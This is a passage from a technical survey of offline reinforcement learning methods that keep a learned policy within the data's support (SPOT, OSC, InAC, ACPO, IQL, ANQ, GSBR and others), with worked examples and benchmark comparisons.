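These *importance weights* also correct the policy when it gives probability to actions outside the support of β. Suppose network errors have moved 20% of πᵢ's probability to an action that β never takes. The dataset has no example of that action, so it adds nothing to the average, and the next policy is trained to put all of its probability on the remaining actions. In practice the correction is only approximate, because STR's actor is a Gaussian and can't give any action a density of exactly zero.

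Two comparisons by Mao and colleagues support this explanation. MPO, an online algorithm with a similar update, clones actions drawn from the current policy instead of recorded ones. It failed on most datasets with narrow coverage when trained offline. Starting STR from a random policy instead of a copy of β made little difference on most tasks, which suggests that the weights pull the policy back. But on Hopper's expert data, where coverage is narrow, the random start led to severe overestimation.

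STR's strongest guarantee assumes exact Q-values, which require unlimited data and a separate table entry for every state and action. Each update then gives a policy at least as good as the last in every state and strictly better in at least one, until STR reaches the best policy within β's support. The support includes every action with β(a|s) > 0, however small the probability. With a finite table of data, it includes every action recorded in that state at least once. An update can't make the policy worse because keeping the current policy, at zero divergence, is always allowed. If no small step improves the policy, no larger step within the support can either, because the average value is linear in the action probabilities.

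When the values are estimates, Mao and colleagues guarantee only a limit on the damage from each update. Written in terms of λ, their bound is

return of πᵢ₊₁ − return of πᵢ ≥ λ/(1 − γ) · KL(πᵢ₊₁‖πᵢ) − 2V_max/(λ(1 − γ)) · E

V_max is the highest possible value of a state, and the KL divergence is averaged over the states that πᵢ visits. E combines the error in the values with the effect of visiting different states. For small steps, the KL divergence is about σ²/(2λ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the estimated advantages. The gain from the step and the loss from value errors both shrink as 1/λ, so a smaller step limits the harm but can't ensure an improvement. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.3, as in the ten-action state, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the value error is below about 0.0002.

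This second guarantee assumes that the network can represent the Bellman targets closely, and that no state-action pair is more than C times as common under πᵢ as in the data. Mao and colleagues consider the second assumption very likely to hold because πᵢ and β have the same support. Shared support can make C finite, but C can still be very large. In the earlier example, β follows the path of ten identical choices once in ten billion attempts, so C is at least ten billion if every path leads to a different state. The value error in the bound grows as the square root of C divided by the size of the dataset.

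### DASCO's second generator

*Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces DASCO, which builds on earlier methods that train a discriminator to distinguish the policy's actions from recorded ones. In those methods, the policy maximises the estimated value plus the log of the discriminator's score. These two aims conflict when the data contain both good and bad actions, because a policy that leaves out β's bad actions is easy to distinguish from the data.

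DASCO adds a second generator and gives the discriminator an equal mix of actions from this generator and the policy π. The second generator is trained only to make the mix look like the data. If the mix matches the data distribution β perfectly, the second generator's distribution must be 2β − π, so it produces the bad actions that the policy avoids. It can't compensate for an action that never occurs under β, so the discriminator pushes the policy away from such actions.

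Probabilities can't be negative, so the mixture can match β only if π takes no action more than twice as often as β. ReDS, the modified version of CQL, has the same limit. In the ten-action state, the policy can take the best action at most 20% of the time, less than the 26% that a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows. In training, a large enough gain in estimated value can push the policy past the twofold limit. Where β takes good actions at least half the time, as in an equal mixture of expert and weaker data, the policy can take only good actions and stay within the limit. DASCO is therefore much closer to a true support constraint on some datasets than on others.

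The policy's objective also weights the estimated value by the ratio of the discriminator's score for the proposed action to its score for the recorded action. High value estimates therefore have less influence when the action is unlikely. In ablations by Vuong and colleagues, this weighting mattered most on the large AntMaze mazes, where it raised the success rate from zero to 64% and 74% on the two datasets, with the second generator in place throughout. Removing the second generator had a smaller effect in their other tests, lowering scores by 9 to 16 points on four datasets.

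### Permitted actions with too little data

The main objection to support constraints is that an action can be in the support and still have too little data behind it, and the weighting experiment supports this objection. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a policy's estimated value is exact for every possible reward function only if the transition probabilities in the data match the true ones wherever the policy goes. One example of each transition is enough in a deterministic environment, but a stochastic environment may require infinitely many.

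Suppose the dataset contains 1,100 visits to a state, in which β took one action 1,000 times and 20 other actions five times each. The common action gives an average reward of 0.5, and each rare action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Each rare action has a 16% chance of being rewarded at least three times out of five, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 was. A learner that picks the action with the highest recorded average will therefore almost always choose a rare action whose recorded average is 0.6 or more but whose true average is 0.3.

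All 21 actions are in β's support, so a support constraint without a threshold does nothing to limit this mistake. A KL limit protects the policy from errors in the values here because it keeps the policy close to β's proportions. With a limit of half a nat, the policy could take any one of the rare actions at most 18% of the time, and all 20 together less than half the time.

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons to expect small errors throughout the support. The first is that a flexible network can fit any action in the training data, however rare. But if an action appears only five times and the outcomes were lucky, a network that fits their average still overestimates its value. The second is that training can give rare actions more weight, in proportion to 1/β(a|s). This improves the network's fit to those actions but adds no information about them. Kumar and colleagues tried it with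 BEAR, and it didn't help.

A threshold of ε = 1% would exclude all 20 rare actions in the example, since β takes each about 0.5% of the time. But the threshold, like a KL limit, depends on proportions, not counts, so it would still exclude these actions if the dataset were a hundred times larger and had 500 examples of each.

Most of these algorithms therefore add some protection against value errors. BEAR, BCQ and EMaQ train several Q-functions and rely mainly or entirely on the lowest estimate, while DASCO uses its weighting. STR relies on small steps, and on Hopper's medium data it overestimated values and became unstable when λ was too low. With a penalty that rises gradually as β's density falls, like SPOT's, the policy chooses a rare action only if its estimated value is much higher than a common action's.

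## What changes when the limit is placed on the behaviour policy's density?

A density penalty of −log β(a|s) leaves out the entropy part of a KL limit, so the policy can take one well-supported action every time without extra penalty. But a heavy penalty pushes the policy towards β's most common action even if that action is bad. Later methods try to avoid this by changing the penalty's shape or adjusting its strength during training.

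### From a threshold in every state to an average penalty

SPOT, the 2022 algorithm by Wu and colleagues, starts from a support constraint. Its policy is deterministic, so let π(s) be the one action it takes in state s. The policy should maximise the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the recorded states, subject to

log β(π(s)|s) > log ε in every state s

With continuous states, this is an infinite number of conditions. Wu and colleagues replace them with a single condition on the average, which they call a heuristic approximation:

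average over recorded states of log β(π(s)|s) > log ε

They then turn the condition into a penalty, so that the policy maximises

average over recorded states of [Q(s, π(s)) + λ · log β(π(s)|s)]

Averaging lets safe choices in some states make up for risky ones in others. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the dataset contains two equally common states. If the policy takes an action that has probability 0.9 under β in one state, it can take an action that has probability 0.003 under β in the other and still meet the condition.

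Turning the condition into a penalty removes ε. SPOT keeps λ fixed during offline training, and Wu and colleagues chose its value by trying fewer than ten settings and running the resulting policies in the simulator. The penalty also varies between actions well inside the support. It is 1.03λ larger for an action that β takes 25% of the time than for one it takes 70% of the time, although a threshold of 0.1 would allow both.

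SPOT's penalty covers only the current action, and its Q-function is trained on the original rewards. Its policy may therefore choose a common action that leads to states where every good action is rare. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) shows that a KL penalty over a whole run is equivalent to changing the reward at every step, so the Q-values include the penalties on later actions. The density constraints in that paper limit how often the learned policy takes an action or visits a state, and do not involve β's density.

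To check that λ controls the density, Wu and colleagues trained policies on D4RL locomotion data with λ between 0.05 and 0.5. The policies with a smaller λ took low-density actions much more often. They then compared SPOT with five other methods at similar constraint strengths, which they measured by the 5th percentile of log β over the recorded states. SPOT had the best returns at each strength. However, they estimated the densities with SPOT's own estimator, which gives SPOT some advantage.

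Leaving out the entropy part can also hurt performance. When Wu and colleagues gave SPOT a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus, the policy soon became almost deterministic and did poorly on AntMaze. They suggest that a deterministic policy can settle on an action whose value is overestimated and spread the error through the Bellman targets. The standard version of SPOT builds on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that averages over some of these errors by adding random noise to the next action in each target. A version with an entropy bonus also failed on AntMaze, so entropy alone does not solve the problem.

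### Three actions and three penalties

Consider a single state with three actions whose values are known exactly.

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under β | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Q + 0.5 log β | −0.18 | 0.31 | **0.50** |
| Q + 0.8 log β | −0.29 | **−0.11** | −0.40 |
| Q + 1.0 log β | **−0.36** | −0.39 | −1.00 |

A deterministic policy with SPOT's penalty takes the action with the highest score (in bold). It switches from the third action to the second when λ passes 0.62, and to the first when λ passes 0.97. At λ = 1, the policy always takes the worst action and earns nothing, while β earns 0.35 on average.

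A hard threshold of 0.01 permits all three actions, so the best permitted policy earns 2. A threshold of 0.1 excludes the third action, which reduces the most a policy can earn to 1. Only a threshold of at least 0.25 would force the policy to take the first action.

The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards double, a penalty with λ = 1 has the effect that λ = 0.5 had before, and the policy moves from the worst action to the best. SPOT reduces this dependence by dividing the Q-values in each training batch by their average absolute size. A threshold excludes the same actions whatever the scale of the rewards and however wrong the Q-values are. If the network overestimated the third action's Q-value as 20, SPOT's penalty would not stop the policy from taking that action even at λ = 1, but a threshold of 0.1 would still exclude it.

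### A step at the threshold

Gao and colleagues designed their 2025 method, OSC (short for "only support constraint"), to remove the pull towards common actions. They start from the total probability that π gives to actions inside β's support. Adding this to the objective with a weight of λ means that the policy maximises

average over recorded states and π's actions of [Q(s, a) + λ · (1 if β(a|s) > ε, otherwise 0)]

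Every action outside the support receives a penalty of λ, and actions inside it receive none. In the three-action state with ε = 0.1, any λ above 1 makes the policy take the second action. Raising λ to 100 doesn't change this, whereas under SPOT's penalty a λ of 1 already makes the policy worse than β.

An exact step is flat on both sides of the threshold, so it gives the actor no gradient to follow. Gao and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid, which is steep but smooth. The sigmoid is still almost flat far from the threshold, so it does little to bring back a policy that has moved well outside the support. The penalty also cannot exceed λ, so the actor can still prefer an action whose value the network overestimates by more than λ. SPOT's penalty has no upper limit, although it grows only logarithmically as the density falls.

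The three-action state also shows how sensitive the step is to density errors near the threshold. Suppose ε is 0.06, so that the third action, with a true probability of 0.05, is forbidden. If that probability is estimated as 0.065, the whole penalty disappears and the policy switches to the third action. The same error changes SPOT's score for that action by only 0.13 at λ = 0.5. The switch raises the reward here, but it would be harmful if the third action's value were overestimated.

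Gao and colleagues motivate the method with a small grid in which the agent must alternate between moving right and moving down to reach the goal. A wrong move ends the run. β makes the correct move less often as it nears the goal. They trained two methods on a million recorded steps. BRAC, which uses a KL penalty, learned a policy that became less reliable near the goal, just as β did. SPOT did well where the correct move was fairly common, but failed where the wrong move was much more common.

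On D4RL, OSC scored a total of 818 on the nine locomotion datasets, and SPOT scored 773. Part of this gain comes from the diffusion model that OSC uses to estimate the density. But when Gao and colleagues used the same diffusion model with SPOT's penalty, OSC still did better in every locomotion task they tested, so the shape of the penalty matters too. On the six AntMaze datasets, OSC scored a total of 374 and SPOT scored 360, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation of either total.

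Placing the limit on the behaviour policy's density makes λ easier to choose but the threshold harder to choose. On Walker2d's medium data, returns were poor when λ was small but hardly changed once it was large enough. The threshold had to be moderate, because a low one allowed actions with unreliable value estimates and a high one excluded good actions.

### Cancelling β's proportions

Another way to remove the pull towards common actions is to change the weights in advantage-weighted cloning. Let α be the temperature, which has the role that λ had in the earlier formula for a KL limit. That formula gives π ∝ β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α), where ∝ means "proportional to". Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add −log β to the exponent:

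π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α − log β(a|s))

The two factors of β cancel for every action that β takes, leaving π ∝ exp(Q/α). Actions that β never takes still get zero probability. In the three-action state, a thousand recordings contain about 700, 250 and 50 examples of the three actions. Dividing each example's weight by β gives every action the same total weight before Q is taken into account.

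This policy maximises the average Q plus α times its entropy, using only actions in β's support. As α approaches zero, it approaches the policy that always takes the best supported action. (The theorem as printed sends the temperature to infinity for the policy, which would make the policy choose at random.) Xiao and colleagues prove that repeated Bellman updates with this rule converge when the Q-function is a table. They also prove that each round of policy updates keeps the policy within the support and leaves it at least as good as before, counting the entropy bonus.

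The InAC algorithm trains the actor only on recorded actions. Like STR, it needs an estimate of β only at those actions. But the estimate appears in the denominator of the weight, so if it is ten times too low for a rare action, that action gets ten times too much weight. InAC also has no threshold, so a single recording is enough to put an action in the support.

Early in training, InAC's training targets can also depend on actions outside the data, because it estimates each state's value using actions from the current policy. Xiao and colleagues expect this to fade as the actor update makes such actions less likely.

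InAC was tested in a small maze of four rooms against an exact method that is given the actions that appear in the data. All the Q-values started above their true levels, to make overestimation certain. InAC reached the same policy as the exact method on expert data, on random data, and on a dataset with every downward move in one room removed. Ordinary Q-learning did poorly and sometimes failed completely. IQL, whose value estimates depend on how often β takes each action, did poorly when most of the data came from bad actions.

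On D4RL locomotion data, InAC beat IQL on all four types of dataset, from expert to medium-replay, in a statistical test over 40 runs for each. This is reasonable evidence that cancelling β's proportions helps, although the two algorithms differ in other ways.

### One formula for three constraints

The KL formula contains one factor of β and InAC's contains none. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, allow anything in between or beyond. Their policy maximises Q plus an entropy bonus, subject to the same condition on the average of log β as SPOT's. If λ is the price of that condition and ν makes the probabilities add up to 1, then at the best policy

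Q(s, a) − α · [1 + log π(a|s)] + λ · log β(a|s) + ν = 0

for every action, and therefore

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α) · β(a|s)^(λ/α)

Setting λ = 0 gives InAC's policy, which comes from a support constraint with an entropy bonus. Setting λ = α gives the policy for a KL limit. Han and colleagues describe very large values of λ as imitation, because the policy then depends mostly on β.

The next table applies the formula to the three-action state with α = 1. The last column swaps β's probabilities for the first and third actions, so β takes the best action 70% of the time.

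| Policy | Probabilities of the three actions | Mean value | Mean value if β is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| β itself | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| λ = 0 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| λ = 1 | 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.81 | 1.87 |
| λ = 3 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.002 | 0.11 | 1.98 |

When β is poor, the learned policy's mean value falls steadily as λ rises, and it drops below β's own 0.35 once λ exceeds about 1.86. At λ = 3, the learned policy earns 0.11, because it takes β's most common action even more often than β does. Calling a large λ "imitation" is therefore misleading. Plain behaviour cloning corresponds to keeping λ equal to α and making both very large.

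When β is good, the order reverses. The policy with λ = 0 makes no use of the higher probability β gives the best action, and it earns slightly less than β because the entropy bonus makes it take the other actions a third of the time. Lowering α to 0.1 while keeping λ = 0 makes the policy take the best action almost every time in both cases.

Only λ = α gives a simple guarantee. The policy then maximises its average Q minus α times its KL divergence from β. Since β has zero divergence from itself, the policy's average Q must be at least as high as β's, provided the Q-values are correct.

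SPOT also fits the formula, since its deterministic policy is the limit as α shrinks to zero while λ stays positive. Han and colleagues class SPOT as a support constraint, but the example shows that it can give up better actions that are permitted. At λ = 1, the KL policy and SPOT's policy have the same coefficient on log β, yet the KL policy earns 0.81 and SPOT's earns nothing, because in this example the entropy term stops the KL policy from settling on the most common action.

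At λ = 0, nothing in the formula itself limits the policy to β's support. The price of the density condition is zero, and any number to the power of zero is 1, including zero by the usual convention. The limit comes entirely from the training method, which clones recorded actions with the weights

exp(A(s, a)/α) · β(a|s)^((λ−α)/α)

This sum includes only recorded actions. Han and colleagues note that if the actor learns from its own actions instead, setting λ = 0 gives the objective of SAC, which fails offline.

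### How ACPO adjusts the penalty

Since the best λ depends on the data, Han and colleagues' algorithm, ACPO, adjusts it during training. After each batch, it updates

λ ← λ − η · (average log β of π's actions − log ε)

and resets λ to zero if the result is negative. If the policy's actions are too rare under β, λ rises. If they are more common than the condition requires, λ falls. This works because a higher λ always raises the average log β of the formula's policy, or at least leaves it unchanged. Han and colleagues prove that the rate of increase equals the variance of log β over the policy's actions, divided by α. The step size η is 0.00001, so if the average stays one nat too low, it takes 10,000 updates to raise λ by 0.1, which is its starting value on D4RL.

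ACPO requires choosing a density limit instead of λ. Han and colleagues set log ε by hand, at −0.2 for HalfCheetah and AntMaze, −0.7 for Walker2d and −5 for Hopper. The method also keeps one λ for all states, so it does not solve the problem of data that are consistent in some states and varied in others.

In their experiments, λ usually rose early in training and then fell. They attribute this to the Q-values, which are unreliable at first and lead the actor to take unfamiliar actions. However, the update to λ uses only densities and does not measure whether the Q-values are correct. λ may instead rise because an untrained policy takes actions with a low density, and fall once training has moved the policy closer to the data.

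Han and colleagues tested ACPO on D4RL and on NeoRL2, a newer benchmark with tasks based on industrial control, nuclear fusion and medicine. Its datasets are small and cover few situations, and many of its tasks have delayed effects or outside disturbances.

| Benchmark | ACPO total (standard deviation) | Best other method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 9 datasets | 803 (9) | DTQL, 798 |
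| D4RL AntMaze, 6 datasets | 432 (25) | SWG, 451 |
| D4RL Kitchen, 2 datasets | 137 (21) | DTQL, 135 |
| NeoRL2, 7 datasets | 512 (43) | TD3+BC, 449 |

DTQL and SWG both use diffusion models, which take more computation. On locomotion and Kitchen, ACPO leads by less than its own standard deviation, and the comparison leaves out OSC, which scored 818 on the same nine locomotion datasets. The NeoRL2 result is more convincing. ACPO had the best score on four of the seven datasets, and its total was well above the 426 scored by the policies that produced the data. It did worse than those policies on one dataset, a version of HalfCheetah with safety requirements.

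Han and colleagues tested whether adjusting λ helps by also running ACPO with λ fixed at 0, at α and at 100. The adjusted version did best on all six datasets they tried. The runs at 0 and α are useful comparisons, although only the adjusted version had a setting chosen for each task. The run at 100 is a poor stand-in for imitation because, with α = 0.1, the cloning weights contain β to the power of 999. An action whose log density is 0.01 higher therefore gets about 22,000 times the weight.

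### Counting visits to the state as well

All these methods place their limit on β(a|s), so they provide little protection in states that the dataset hardly covers. Suppose a state appears once in 10,000 recorded steps, and the action taken there happens to earn a large reward. The estimated probability of that action is 1, so it passes any threshold and its density penalty is zero.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) places the limit on the joint density of states and actions instead. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset that consists of action a in state s. The paper's algorithms use Q(s, a) in Bellman targets only if the estimate of μ(s, a) is at least b. Otherwise they replace Q(s, a) with zero, the lowest value possible when rewards cannot be negative. The policy may choose only actions that pass the same filter.

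The joint density is the product of the state's share of the data, μ(s), and β(a|s). The filter therefore works like a threshold on β that is stricter in rarer states. With b = 0.001, an action needs a probability of at least 10% to pass in a state that makes up 1% of the data, and no action passes in a state that makes up 0.05%. Every action value in that rarer state is zero, so the algorithm also learns to avoid earlier actions that lead to it.

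For discrete states, Liu and colleagues suggest setting b to n₀/n, where n is the size of the dataset and n₀ is the number of examples needed for a reliable estimate. The filter then becomes a minimum count. With n₀ = 50, it would exclude the 20 rare actions from the earlier example, which have five recordings each. Unlike a fixed threshold on β, it would include them once a larger dataset contained 500 recordings of each.

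Liu and colleagues tested the algorithms on two small artificial problems, running each one 100 times on datasets of different sizes and using a minimum count of ten for their own. Methods that threshold β failed in one problem because they relied on values from rarely visited states. In the other, earlier methods became less successful as the dataset grew, because rare events began to appear in the data but too seldom for good estimates. All the methods recovered when the dataset was very large. The algorithms with the joint filter found the best policy in both problems.

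Liu and colleagues also prove a bound that does not require every possible policy to stay near the data. It compares the learned policy with any policy that enters the excluded region with probability at most e. Leaving out constants, logarithms and errors in fitting the networks and densities, the learned policy falls short by at most

V_max/(1 − γ)³ · U/(b√n) + V_max · e/(1 − γ)

Here V_max is the highest possible value and U is the highest density that any policy can give to a state and action. If a good policy stays in well-covered states, e is small and the learned policy should be nearly as good. But the first factor is a million times V_max at γ = 0.99, so the bound is too large to be useful for choosing b. If b is set by a minimum count n₀, so that b = n₀/n, the first term scales as √n/n₀, and the guarantee improves with more data only if n₀ rises faster than √n.

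The filter seems to help in practice. On CartPole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, Liu and colleagues collected 10,000 steps from a good policy with between 10% and 90% random actions. Their algorithm was the only method that beat both cloning and unconstrained Q-learning at every noise level. For each dataset, they chose the best of three values of b, equivalent to minimum counts of 1, 10 and 50. The less varied datasets needed the higher values.

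A second experiment isolates the effect of rare states. BCQ already avoids actions that are rare under β. Using noisy Hopper data, Liu and colleagues added a rule to BCQ that ignores values from the 2% of recorded states with the lowest estimated density. BCQ alone improved on the data and then collapsed during training, while the version with the added rule kept its improvement in an average over five runs.

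The filter requires a density estimate for states as well as actions, which is difficult to obtain when states have many dimensions. It can also rule out a good route because one state along the way is rare in the data. Liu and colleagues suggest checking how often the trained policy's chosen actions pass the filter in the recorded states, and lowering b if they rarely pass.

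## Can the allowed actions be found without estimating probabilities?

A learner can avoid estimating β(a|s) by working directly with examples of β's actions. The simplest rule allows only the recorded actions, and looser rules also allow actions within some distance of a recorded or sampled one. How often β takes an action still affects the results under these rules. The looser rules also rely on the assumption that value estimates are reliable near an example and get worse further away.

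### Learning only from recorded actions

A *sample constraint* restricts value estimates to actions in the dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced the best-known example, implicit Q-learning (IQL).

Where ordinary Q-learning takes the highest value of any next action, with or without data, IQL trains a second network, V(s), to estimate the value of the best recorded one. The network minimises

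average over recorded (s, a) of w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary average. With τ = 0.9, being too low costs nine times as much as being too high by the same amount, so V(s) moves towards the best recorded values. Statisticians call this *expectile regression*. IQL then trains Q towards r + γV(s′) and obtains its policy by advantage-weighted cloning. Neither step uses the value of an unrecorded action.

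The separate V network keeps IQL from overvaluing actions that lead to good states only by luck. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. Applying the expectile with τ = 0.9 directly to the outcomes would value the action at 0.9 instead of 0.5. IQL's Q-function averages over the outcomes first, so the expectile reflects only differences between actions.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V(s) approaches the value of the best action in β's support as τ approaches 1. At lower values of τ, V(s) still depends on how often β chooses each action. The table gives V(s) for a state where the best action earns 1 and all others earn 0.

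| τ | β takes the best action 10% of the time | β takes the best action 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Kostrikov and colleagues set τ to 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for AntMaze, because values close to 1 make training harder. IQL therefore undervalues states where good actions are rare, which is consistent with its poor results in the four-room maze when most of the data came from bad actions. The cloning step adds an implicit KL limit. With the cloning setting used for locomotion, equivalent to λ = 1/3, the policy would take the best of the ten actions in the earlier example 69% of the time.

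When states are continuous, most states in the data have only one recorded action. If the network fitted each state separately, V(s) would equal that action's value for any τ, and IQL would only learn the value of β. IQL can do better because the network gives similar states similar values, so V(s) also reflects better actions recorded in similar states.

In a small U-shaped maze, where the data contained one optimal run and 99 random ones, IQL with τ = 0.95 learned values close to the true optimal ones. A method that only estimated β's values and took one policy improvement step from them produced a poor policy, because those values shrank too quickly with distance from the goal.

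### When nobody recorded the right action

A sample constraint can't find a good action if the data contain nothing close to it. *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an extreme case, in which an agent has to walk right along a line of 102 cells. Only 1% of the recorded steps in odd-numbered cells go right, and all the recorded steps in even-numbered cells go left. A rule that allowed only the actions recorded in each cell, or an exact support constraint, would turn the agent back at every even-numbered cell.

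Their method, PRDC, lets the policy borrow actions from other states. It penalises the distance from the policy's state and action to the nearest recorded pair (ŝ, â):

distance = min over recorded (ŝ, â) of √(w² · ‖s − ŝ‖² + ‖a − â‖²)

The weight w sets how much a difference between states counts. In an even-numbered cell, a step right (+1) is 2 away from the recorded step left (−1) but only w away from a step right in the next cell. If w is below 2, the nearest example is a step right, so the penalty no longer pulls the policy left. PRDC reached the goal in every test run. BEAR and TD3+BC failed on this dataset and on an easier one where 1% of the steps in odd-numbered cells went right and the even-numbered cells had no data.

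Borrowing works well in the example because right is the correct direction everywhere. In the maze of rooms and corridors, a sideways step that is safe in one cell hits a wall in the next, so borrowing it would cause the mistake that the constraint is supposed to prevent. The weight w has to be set to allow useful borrowing but prevent harmful borrowing. A very large w turns the penalty into cloning, and a very small one allows any action that appears anywhere in the dataset. On Hopper's medium data, values from 1 to 5 worked well, while 0.1 and 1,000 did poorly.

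Ran and colleagues prove that PRDC keeps the policy's estimated value close to that of β's action if the Q-function and β both change gradually. The proof also assumes that β takes nearly the same action each time it visits a state. Otherwise, two recorded actions can have very different values even when both are at distance zero. The method also struggles when states have many dimensions, as images do, because differences between states then dominate the distance.

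### A radius around each recorded action

ANQ (adaptive neighbourhood-constrained Q-learning), which Mao and colleagues published in November 2025, stays in the recorded state but lets the action move. It allows any action ã that satisfies

‖ã − a‖ ≤ ε · exp(−α · A(s, a))

for some action a recorded in that state. Here ε is a basic radius and α controls how strongly the radius depends on the advantage. With α = 1, the radius is 2.7ε around an action with an advantage of −1 and 0.37ε around one with an advantage of 1. Mao and colleagues reason that expert actions cluster tightly, so moving away from them mostly adds error, while poor actions leave more to gain from a wider search.

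The allowed set is the union of these neighbourhoods, so a wide one can allow actions that a narrow one leaves out. Suppose ε is 0.1, and the data contain a good torque of 0.5 with an advantage of 1 and a poor torque of 0.3 with an advantage of −1. The good action's neighbourhood runs from 0.46 to 0.54, which is entirely inside the poor action's neighbourhood of 0.03 to 0.57.

ANQ trains an extra network to shift each recorded action towards a higher Q-value. It then fits V(s) to the shifted actions' values with IQL's expectile loss, trains Q towards r + γV(s′), and clones the shifted actions with advantage weights. In practice, a penalty replaces the radius. The extra network maximises

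Q(s, a + shift) − λ · exp(α · A(s, a)) · ‖shift‖

Because λ is fixed, the penalty doesn't keep the action within a set radius of the data. The action keeps moving as long as Q rises faster than the penalty, so it can end up far from the data if overestimated Q-values keep rising steeply over a long distance. In experiments, returns rose and then fell as λ decreased, and the Q-values sometimes diverged when λ was low.

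An ablation shows that the search itself is useful. ANQ scored a total of 875 across twelve locomotion datasets. IQL, which corresponds to ANQ with no shift, scored 719, and a version with random shifts scored 657.

### How many examples the neighbourhoods need

Mao and colleagues prove that neighbourhoods with a fixed radius can approximate the support. Consider one state, where actions have d dimensions and β's support is bounded. The theorem assumes that β lands within a small distance r of any supported action with probability at least C₀rᵈ. Suppose the data contain n independent actions from that state, with

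n ≥ [log N + log(1/δ)] / [C₀ · (ε/2)ᵈ]

where N is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the support. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the neighbourhoods cover the whole support and extend at most ε beyond it.

Halving the radius multiplies the required number of recordings by at least 2ᵈ, or 64 for six torques. For example, suppose β chooses uniformly between −1 and 1 in every dimension, and a neighbourhood contains the actions within 0.2 of a recorded one in each dimension. The table gives the number of recordings the theorem requires for 95% confidence.

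| Action dimensions | Recorded actions needed in one state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 106 |
| 2 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 79,000 |
| 6 | 1.1 billion |

Covering the six-dimensional range would take 5⁶, or 15,625, examples even if they were perfectly spaced. Real behaviour usually fills much less of the space, so fewer would be needed, but D4RL's locomotion data typically contain only one action per state. The theorem therefore can't explain ANQ's results on those datasets. Like IQL's, those results depend on the network generalising between similar states.

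### Noisy data and missing data

Mao and colleagues mixed D4RL's random and expert locomotion data in different proportions, keeping the total at about a million steps, to test ANQ on noisy data. ANQ generally did better than CQL, IQL and SPOT, and its lead grew as the share of expert data fell. A radius that adapted to the advantage also did better than a fixed one. The constraint strength of CQL and SPOT was tuned for each dataset, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain their results. IQL kept τ = 0.7, which makes it undervalue rare expert actions. ANQ used the same setting, but a higher τ might have closed part of IQL's gap.

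For the second test, Mao and colleagues randomly discarded part of the AntMaze data. ANQ beat IQL and SPOT at nearly every level of loss, and the gap widened as more data was removed. This is what we would expect if a sample constraint rules out good actions that are no longer in the data and SPOT's density model gets worse with fewer examples. They also changed λ to 2 for this test, from 0.1 and 5 in their main experiments, to make the neighbourhoods large enough. A user with only a small dataset would have no simulator for finding that setting.

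### Leaving the support while learning online

*GSBR* (Xu, Berg and colleagues, November 2026) uses distance in a different setting, to fine-tune robots that keep acting while they learn. It starts from a base policy trained to imitate demonstrations, which takes the place of β. Such policies often produce several kinds of action, or *modes*, such as reaching for either of two objects.

There are two ways to improve on this policy. *Mode selection* means always choosing the better object. *Local refinement* means adjusting the reach itself, perhaps to an action just outside the base policy's support. A KL limit penalises mode selection, while a hard support constraint allows it but forbids refinement beyond the support.

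GSBR (geometric support behaviour regularisation) allows both. In each state it draws N actions b₁, …, b_N from the base policy and measures each one's distance to its nearest neighbour. A chosen quantile of these distances becomes the radius r. The penalty on an action a is then

[max(0, distance from a to the nearest bᵢ − r)]²

Suppose the samples are −1.05, −0.95, 0.95 and 1.05. Each is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, so r is 0.1. The actor can choose −1 or 1 without penalty. An action of 1.2 has a penalty of 0.0025, while 0, in the gap between the modes, has a penalty of 0.72. TD3+BC penalises the squared distance to base-policy samples, which is lowest at 0, the samples' average.

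Because GSBR relies on samples, its penalty still depends partly on how probable each action is under the base policy. Xu and colleagues use eight samples at a time. A mode with a probability of 10% is missing from 43% of these sets of eight, and the actor is then penalized for choosing it. They prove that the penalty approaches the squared distance to the true support as the number of samples grows, but this guarantees little for eight samples. On the five block-stacking tasks tested, 16 or 32 samples gave slightly lower throughput than eight.

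### How the rival regularisers fared

Xu and colleagues tested GSBR on 19 simulated robot tasks from four benchmarks, with three training runs per task. Average success rose from 33% for the base policy to 95% with GSBR. All the trained methods used the same data and network sizes and were allowed the same amount of online practice.

| Method | How it ties the policy to the base policy | All 19 tasks | OGBench (5 tasks) | LIBERO (5 tasks) |
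|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | No further training | 33% | 0% | 49% |
| TD3+BC | Squared distance to sampled actions | 79% | 73% | 54% |
| RLT | Squared distance to one sample, which the actor sees | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| Residual policy | Adds a limited correction to one sample | 83% | 68% | 78% |
| BFN | Takes the sample with the highest Q | 77% | 69% | 66% |
| DSRL | Steers the random noise fed to the base policy | 82% | 67% | 81% |
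| EXPO-FT | Limited corrections, then picks the highest Q | 89% | 80% | 82% |
| DICE-RL | Penalised corrections, then picks the highest Q | 75% | 40% | 74% |
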